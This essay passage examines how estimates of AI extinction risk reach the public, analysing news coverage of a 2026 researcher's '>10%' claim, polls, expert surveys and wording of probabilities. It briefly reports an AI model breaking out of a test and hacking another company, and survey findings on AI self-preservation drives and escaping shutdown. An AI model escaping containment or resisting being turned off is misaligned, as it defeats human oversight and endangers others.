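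These figures can make the public look less able than it is. Only about 12% of adults reach literacy Level 4, where tasks commonly require the reader to take conditional information into account. But those tasks also involve long, dense texts full of distracting information, so the figure doesn't measure how many adults understand an "if". The experiments with packs of cards suggest that far more than 12% do. Many adults at Level 2 can also carry out calculations with several steps. The survey gives a speaker good reason to do the multiplication for the audience and to avoid hiding the condition in a long paragraph.

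### Losing a few listeners at each step

Even an attentive audience can lose the thread of a long argument. Suppose that 90% of listeners understand each step of a four-step chain, and that understanding one step is independent of understanding the others. The share who follow the whole chain is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

If nine in ten people understood each of four steps, a third of the audience would still miss at least one. A speaker who asked about only one step would therefore overestimate how many people followed the whole argument. For 90% of listeners to follow all four steps, about 97% would need to understand each one. With six steps, as in Joe Carlsmith's report, and 90% understanding each, only 53% would follow everything.

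Listeners probably don't miss steps independently of one another, just as the steps of the AI chain are probably not independent. Someone who is tired, distracted or unfamiliar with percentages is likely to miss several steps. If the same tenth of the audience missed every step, 90% would follow the whole chain, but if each step lost a different tenth, only 60% would. The 66% figure also applies only to people who are listening. If only a quarter of the people who saw a headline opened the article, and 66% of those followed it, about 16% of the people who saw the headline would understand the claim.

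Listeners who miss a step may not notice. They may fill the gap with something familiar from films, or with what they already think of technology companies, and then agree or disagree with the result. The speaker won't find out unless someone asks the listeners to repeat the claim.

### Why a larger audience gets fewer words

Raymond Arnold, a writer on the forum LessWrong, goes further in *You Get About Five Words* (2019). He argues that the more people someone needs to coordinate, the less that person can tell them. With one colleague, they can talk for hours and clear up any confusion. They can ask ten people to read a couple of books. A hundred people won't all read the same books, so they share something closer to several blog posts, and a thousand people might share one post. For many thousands, Arnold thinks the limit is about five words.

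Arnold says at the start of his post that the numbers are made up or poorly sourced. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post, thought its core was true and important but that Arnold hadn't justified the number. Readers couldn't tell why the limit was five words and not ten, or whether it applied to hundreds of people or millions. In *You get about how many words exactly* (2026), Arnold replies that people can hold about four to seven items in mind at once, so a message that gets only a moment of their attention has to fit within that limit. Filan objects that one item can be much larger than one word. Arnold is unsure of the mechanism, and the number is best treated as a slogan.

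His account of how messages change when people repeat them is more useful. People who pass on an idea usually want to combine it with a point of their own, so they shorten it again. In his example, "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" becomes "AI will kill us" and then just "AI doom". (ML is machine learning, the method behind current AI.) The first version is blunt, but it applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. The second changes "would" to "will" and applies to AI in general, and the third is no longer a claim.

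Arnold limits his rule to people who aren't already motivated to make an effort, and says a speaker can sometimes use the five words to persuade people to read more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post, *You have about Five Words*, pointed out that at least a thousand members of that movement had probably read a book's worth of the same material. They could discuss complicated ideas in groups because they had all chosen to do the reading.

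### When people have time and a reason

Citizens' assemblies give members of the public the time to study a subject and a reason to do so, which most audiences lack. The organisers choose people by lottery, usually pay them, and bring them together for several days or weekends to hear from and question experts and agree on recommendations. Over six weekends in 2020, 108 members of Climate Assembly UK discussed how the country could reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The subject involves uncertain forecasts and policies that depend on one another, much like the steps in an argument about AI risk.

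The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and then answer the questionnaire again. Participants typically know more of the relevant facts by the end, and many have changed their opinions.

Organisers have used both approaches for AI. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions about AI chatbots with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents, who spent three weekends drafting recommendations on AI. Both dealt mainly with how people should use and govern AI, and neither tested whether participants could follow a chain of conditional probabilities.

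A sensible recommendation from a group also doesn't prove that every member understood the evidence, and people who agree to spend several weekends on public policy are probably more willing to make an effort than those who decline. But these events do suggest that ordinary people can handle complicated, uncertain subjects. Unlike someone who glances at a warning about AI between two other posts, the participants had briefing material, time to read it and experts to question, and they knew that somebody wanted their answer.

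### Who owes the effort?

Yudkowsky thinks the speaker should do the work. If an explanation doesn't go back far enough to reach what the audience accepts, he writes, "you're just talking to yourself." The speaker is also the only person who knows which steps are missing, and can add them once for everybody. If an extra hour of editing saves each of 100,000 readers one minute, it saves them almost 1,700 hours. And the speaker is usually the one who wanted the conversation, since few people ask a stranger about AI risk.

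Listeners have some responsibilities. A chained claim has conditions, and a speaker who removes every condition a hurried reader might overlook ends up making a different claim. Listeners who notice a gap in a specialist's argument could ask whether they have missed a step before deciding the argument is bad. They can't do this for everybody, though, because cranks also say their critics haven't done the reading. The duty is clearer for people who pass a claim on, since they become speakers themselves. Sundar says people have a responsibility to check what they share, though he also suggests platforms could slow them down, for instance by making them confirm they have read an article before sharing it.

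The two views conflict most over headlines. If the speaker is responsible for the effort, a headline needs the condition as well as the number so that it is accurate for someone who reads nothing else, whereas if the reader is responsible, the headline can leave the condition to the article. The Facebook data make the second view hard to defend, at least for headlines that people will forward. Researchers rarely write the headlines about their own work, but they can avoid giving reporters sentences that mislead out of context.

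In an interview, only the interviewer can ask the speaker questions. A speaker who trusts listeners to do their part will answer the question as put and rely on the interviewer to ask about anything unclear. But a well-prepared interviewer may also have the curse of knowledge and not think to ask what "superintelligence" means. A speaker who accepts the burden will explain the word without being asked, and will repeat the condition whenever the number comes up, because some people will have started listening halfway through.

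A writer can reasonably expect more effort from readers of a report. They chose to open it, they can go back to a definition they have forgotten, and many of them have a professional reason to get it right. But most people who hear about a report will rely on someone who may have read only the summary, so the summary needs to give the date and the conditions next to the number.

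## What happened when a 10% estimate reached the news in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he didn't give a probability.

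The estimate came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who had not resigned. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. CBS News reported his reply on the Wednesday in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than the smartest people.

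In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

The same Wednesday, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he, too, would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When Derbyshire repeated the figure, he said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow… oh my God." *Newsnight* led its post on X with that exchange.

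NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. So he thought 1% was too low and 10% was defensible, which isn't quite the same as giving his own estimate. Derbyshire had also supplied the 10% figure, so viewers shouldn't count Hinton's answer as a second, independent estimate that matched Hubinger's. He probably wasn't just echoing Derbyshire, though, because he had been saying about 10% since 2023.

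### A number without its steps

Hubinger's 10% is an overall probability, so it already accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the decade and the chance that somebody solves alignment first. In his follow-up, he named the first part of a chain, from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence, but didn't give a probability for any step.

Very different chains could lead to the same number. Suppose AI can kill everyone only if superintelligence exists. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive within ten years reaches 10% overall if they think it would have an 11% chance of killing everyone. Someone who is 50% sure must think that chance is 20%, and someone who is 20% sure must think it is 50%. A reader who expects superintelligence to take much longer than a decade has a good reason to reject Hubinger's figure, but cannot tell from the post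 whether they agree with him about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

Hinton added that AI could kill people by designing viruses, carrying out cyberattacks or causing chaos just by talking to people, and that there were countless other ways it could get rid of us "if it wanted ...". These are different ways the last step of the chain could happen. They all depend on AI wanting to get rid of us, and he didn't say how likely that was.

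The ">" sign makes 10% a lower limit, so someone whose estimate is 11% and someone whose estimate is 60% could both have written Hubinger's sentence.

### What the headlines changed

Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to reports cited by Chen (2026). The headline of Chen's article in Auton AI News, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, had the wrong date and the wrong person. Tom's Hardware's headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, was much closer to what Hubinger wrote. Maxwell's (2026) in SFist, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, was somewhere between the two. The headlines in The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), and Eastern Eye, *Why are companies unable to do anything*, left out the number.

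The table compares Hubinger's posts with these headlines, The News International's subheading, and the one-sentence summaries that accompany links to Maxwell's and Chen's articles.

| | Whose view | Chance | Time span | Condition | Who said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's posts | His own | More than 10% | Next decade | None on the number | Hubinger |
| CBS News | A researcher's | More than 10% | None | None | "Anthropic researcher" |
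| Tom's Hardware | A researcher's | More than 10% | Next 10 years | None | "Anthropic safety researcher" |
| Maxwell | A researcher's | 10% | 10 years | "without proper safeguards" | Hubinger |
| Chen | A researcher's | 10%, or more than 10% in the summary | By 2030 | "unchecked AI development" | Coxon |
| The News International | A researcher's | None | 10 years | None | "Anthropic researcher" |
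| Eastern Eye | Something companies know | None | Next decade | None | Nobody |

Chen seems to have combined two statements. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is around 2030, and Hubinger wrote about the next decade, which runs to 2036. Moving the 10% to 2030 makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance over the first four. The chance by 2030 is probably lower than that, since Hubinger thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Hindustan Times made the opposite mistake and reported that Coxon had warned about "the next decade".

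Maxwell's added condition makes the claim weaker. A 10% chance of extinction "without proper safeguards" implies a lower overall chance if people might put good safeguards in place. For example, if there were a 50% chance of proper safeguards and they removed all the risk, the overall chance would be 5%. Maxwell may have been summarizing Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger gave that as a reason for concern, and his estimate already includes the possibility that someone finds a plan.

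Both articles quote Hubinger correctly further down. Chen's first sentence attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the time span as a decade, which contradicts the headline. Someone who opened either article could have spotted the problem, but many people share links without opening them.

Crediting the number to Coxon also hides that the person who gave it still works at Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also credited Coxon in the text of *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a report on Hinton's interview. It reported that Derbyshire was surprised because Hinton had more or less agreed with Coxon's estimate of more than 10%, but Coxon hadn't made one.

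Eastern Eye asked in its headline why companies can't do anything "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. This presents one employee's estimate as an established fact that companies are ignoring. Hubinger's wording made the mistake easier, because he used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, then switched to "I personally" in the next sentence to give his own number. Financial Express avoided this mistake by telling readers that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to human extinction, that Hubinger considered today's models a low risk, and that no hard data supported the figure. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* also included "more than 10%", the ten-year timeframe and the remark about existing models.

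Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then gave a number. Even the careful headlines, from CBS News and Tom's Hardware, combined the two into a more than 10% chance that AI "could" do it. Read literally, that means a more than 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a more than 10% chance that it does. Few readers will take it that way, but a careful one might. Tom's Hardware also told readers that the figure was "just slightly less" than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The comparison gives American football fans a feel for 10%, but "more than 10%" sets only a lower bound, so it can't be described as slightly less than another figure.

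These are a few examples from extensive coverage, and they show what kinds of changes happened but not how common each was.

### Different numbers for different claims

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) described four estimates as "different numbers on the same claim": Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's more than 10%, a range of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty. All four men think the present course is unsafe, but Amodei's range is for a catastrophe to civilisation, which some people might survive. Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, and Hubinger's figure doesn't assume that anybody will. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of what superhuman AI would do, but thinks it has a 15% chance of arriving this decade, could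 end up close to Hubinger's number.

Hinton returned to the subject in October. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, a Chinese article about his interview with the Guardian, reports that he gave a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades. He was answering Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had objected that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

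DoNews presents the new range as an increase on the 10% he gave in 2023. It is also higher than the figure he accepted on *Newsnight*, but that figure covered a single decade, and the probability should be higher over a longer period. But his expectations about timing had also changed. According to 凤凰网, he said in the September interview that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

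### What the polls asked

Within weeks, several pollsters had asked Americans about AI and human survival. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the main results. The other figures in the table come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults; Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

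| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
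| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only the Politico question is about how large the risk is, and even that has no end date. The CBS and Quinnipiac questions are about worry and concern, which depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Parents may worry about a child's flight without thinking the plane will probably crash. CBS still titled its video report by Salvanto *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, which presents worry as a prediction.

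The Politico result changed in similar ways. Its three groups add up to 63% who see at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented this judgement about risk as fear, although the article quotes Politico's own summary, that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That summary is also loose, since many of the other 37% may think that AI could do it but that the risk is small. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the poll as being about the "odds" of extinction. Landymore's (2026) title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, changed the result the most, since "moderate" was the most common of the three answers that make up the majority.

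Politico also asked whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI is already good enough, or continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Some 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that another 22% didn't know. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Coxon had evidently expected that suspicion, because he wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt.

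### Why "moderate risk" isn't a probability

We can't tell from the Politico poll how many Americans agree with Hubinger that the chance is above 10%. If everyone who said "moderate" had something like 20% in mind, at least 63% would be above his figure. If they meant 5%, and those who said "significant" meant 30%, it might be only 37%. And if those who said "significant" also meant 5%, because they consider even a 5% chance of everyone dying significant, it could be as low as 17%.

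The answer options don't form a single scale either. "Almost certain" describes a probability, while a "significant" risk can be a likely one or a severe one. Two people could therefore choose different answers even if both put the chance at 5%, or both choose "moderate" when their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Converting each word into a percentage would add the analyst's own guess to the results.

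People asked whether AI will "eventually" destroy humanity may be thinking of the 2030s or of the next century. A pollster can at least specify the time span. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50 years.

These questions are all about people's views of AI rather than what Hubinger wrote, so the answers can't show whether anyone understood his claim. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, was most concerned about self-driving trucks taking his job. On the larger danger, he mentioned *Terminator* and said people relate to it. Someone thinking of a film could give a pollster the same answer as someone who had read Hubinger's posts closely.

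### Did the post change anyone's mind?

The polls came out soon after the posts, but the timing alone doesn't show that the posts influenced the results. To show even that opinion had changed, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before September.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This result can't be meaningfully compared with Politico's poll, because the questions were worded differently and this survey covered only registered voters. Depending on which Politico figure is used, the change over three months could look like an enormous rise (to 63%), a modest rise (to the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain) or a fall (to the 17% who said "almost certain"). Jain's title also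 overstates the result, because the voters who supposedly "don't care" are those who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues.

Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, 53% did, which the pollster describes as little changed. This is some evidence against a large swing in general attitudes to AI. But people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives, and opinion could have shifted and shifted back in the six months between the polls.

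YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18–21 September, reports a rise in concern, but Hubinger's post is only one of several possible causes. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models broke out of a test and hacked another company. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution. Shortly after Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported. People polled in mid-September might have heard about all of these events or none. To separate the effect of the post from that of other news, a researcher would have to show it to a random half of a group and then ask everyone the same questions.

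## Should the speaker give a number?

Evan Hubinger wrote in a post that there was a 10% chance AI would kill everyone, though he could have said only that it might. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated marketing. Some critics thought it was fine to warn people and objected only to the percentage.

### The case against

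Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a percentage implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. He thinks most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment research at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's. But epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and populations to study, whereas nobody has observed AI causing an extinction. Gold also cites a post by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, arguing that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

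Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields it is supposed to come from. That is a fair criticism, since someone who trains language models may know nothing about viruses, but it applies to virologists too, who may know nothing about training language models. A chained claim crosses several fields, and probably nobody is an expert on every step.

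The most detailed version of the objection is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. Car insurers can count past accidents, but human extinction has no past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think substitutes such as animal extinctions tell us nothing about losing control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have only personal judgement to go on, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

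We often trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two give different answers for only one event in a hundred, and even then the difference is tiny. With a lowest permitted answer of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

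1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score

These are two standard ways of marking forecasts. For ε = 1%, they require about a hundred million forecasts and a trillion.

This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. A test made up of rare events could therefore expose the habit. The formula also gives a much smaller number, about 10,000 forecasts with the logarithmic score, for someone who never goes below 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at forecasting events like elections carries over to AI at all, and a better test of rare events wouldn't settle that.

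They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, not to forecasting as an academic activity. They think a state that restricts AI has to justify the restrictions to people who disagree, and that a guess can't do this. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's former name), asked whether the uncertainty also weakens their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary, since they can't be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would add that policies should also help if the risk is high.

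The critics also find it hard to avoid estimates. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies that their own limit for optimism is near 0.015%. Gold writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", which is also an estimate, though readers can't tell from "serious" how large it is.

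### What experts answer

One employee's percentage would carry more authority if other specialists gave similar ones. The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 results. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports those figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the same question to 241 language models. The table also includes results from a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind.

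| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter at 1% or more |
| Language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

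The researchers' median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but their mean rose by only about an eighth, to 18%. People probably favour round numbers when answering such questions, so a fairly small shift in opinion could move the median that far. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers give very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A speaker can truthfully quote either "10%" or "18%" as the researchers' estimate, and few listeners will know to ask which average it is.

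AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. On the other hand, the survey recruited people through scientific conferences and a journal, so it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish there less than they used to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

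Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio reports that researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the likelihood that people who choose to work on AI expect a lot from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think these high expectations also raise estimates of the danger, because a more powerful technology can do more damage.

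Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median estimate of around 50% before anyone on stage had spoken. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former AI company staff, quotes estimates of about half from Geoffrey Irving and at least 10% from Neel Nanda, who called his own number absurdly high. The interviewers admit they found people through their own contacts.

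The language models' estimates were much closer together than human experts' estimates are. This is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models were trained on largely the same text, which probably included reports of earlier surveys.

A correct survey figure can still mislead if the speaker doesn't say what outcome it refers to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of having "catastrophic outcomes" within five years if nothing changes. The examples of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, at first reported one result from a newer panel as the probability of rapid AI progress. According to the corrected wording, quoted in a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the average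 expert thought 23% of the panel would say by 2030 that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer while being sure that the 23% would be wrong.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. It covered their beliefs about AI as well as their "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents thought of AI as a controllable tool, and others as an agent that may escape control.

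The clusters disagreed about particular steps in the chain. For example, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, but on a scale from 1 to 5, academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. About half of the respondents expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Two experts who give different totals may therefore agree about how capable AI will become and disagree about whether an off switch will work, and the public can't learn this from the totals alone.

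Many respondents didn't know the arguments they were accepting or rejecting. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on, or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field takes this to mean that better explanations would help, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The survey reached only about ten safety researchers, most through a fellowship programme on AI safety.

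Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth held both views.

### What listeners make of words

A speaker who takes Gold's advice has to use words such as "serious", "likely" or "unlikely". Intelligence analysts learned long ago how differently people read them. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the office that produced the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he would put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean something much lower. Kent then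 asked the others who had agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ranged from 20 to 80 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed. (The attack never came.)

Kent proposed assigning each phrase a range of probabilities, and described the scheme in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5. A speaker using that scale would describe a 10% chance of human extinction as "almost certainly not".

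The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also uses a fixed scale. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. People's answers were too close to the middle, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when they could consult the scale. Putting the range next to the phrase, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought their answers closer to the official meanings. Budescu and other colleagues found the same benefit in 2014 with samples from 24 countries, although many people still misread the phrases.

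The choice of words also affects what people pay attention to. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), compared phrases that convey about the same probability. In one experiment, 481 people in the UK saw climate forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
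|---|---|---|
| Mean probability people understood | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why it would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to an outcome beyond anything in the models | 60% | 11% |

People read "unlikely" as a slightly higher probability than "a small chance", yet almost all of them completed a sentence containing "unlikely" with a reason why the event wouldn't happen. A speaker who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore seem to be disputing the danger, while one who says "there is a small chance" seems to be pointing it out.

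In a later experiment with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues also tested a numerical range, 10–33%. Like "a small probability", the range drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, and people thought more scientists would agree with it than with the "unlikely" version. So a number isn't entirely neutral either. The wording made no detectable difference to how concerned people were.

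Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots and people roughly agree on extremes such as "impossible" but diverge on words such as "maybe". A chatbot might use "likely" for 80%, he writes, where a reader assumes about 65%. If a chatbot summarised a four-step argument with "likely" at each step, the intended probability would be 41%, but a reader who multiplied correctly could arrive at 18%, less than half of that.

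### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Speakers sometimes avoid ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them sound incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, they presented figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true value might be higher or lower. One experiment ran in a real article on the BBC News website.

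People noticed the uncertainty in both versions. The numerical range did little or no harm to their trust in the figure or its source, while the verbal warning lowered trust modestly. The researchers didn't establish why, but without a range, readers have to guess how wrong the figure might be.

The experiments mostly used measured figures with fairly narrow ranges. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk ran from 1% to 40% when he varied his assumptions. Listeners may take a range that wide as an admission that the speaker doesn't know, and they would be roughly right. The experiments give speakers some reason to expect that people will forgive an honest range, but they don't prove that people will forgive one this wide.

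### Meteorites and nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators once published a chained estimate for a kind of accident with hardly any record, and their experience is probably the closest precedent for a public number on AI risk. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, came out in October 1975. His team started with an event such as a broken cooling pipe, estimated the probability that each successive safety system would work, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. To estimate how often a system would fail, they worked backwards from the failure to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

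The study estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 a year. Most readers saw only the executive summary, which focused on deaths. It estimated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same frequency it gave for meteorite strikes that deadly.

The same study could have produced a very different summary. A yearly risk of one in 20,000 per reactor becomes one in 200 across 100 reactors, or about an 18% chance of at least one melted core in 40 years. That figure alone would also have been misleading, because the team expected most such accidents to kill few people or none. But the comparison with meteorites counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out the cancers that might follow years later. It also put an estimate built from a long chain of assumptions next to everyday risks with solid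 records, as though both were equally well known.

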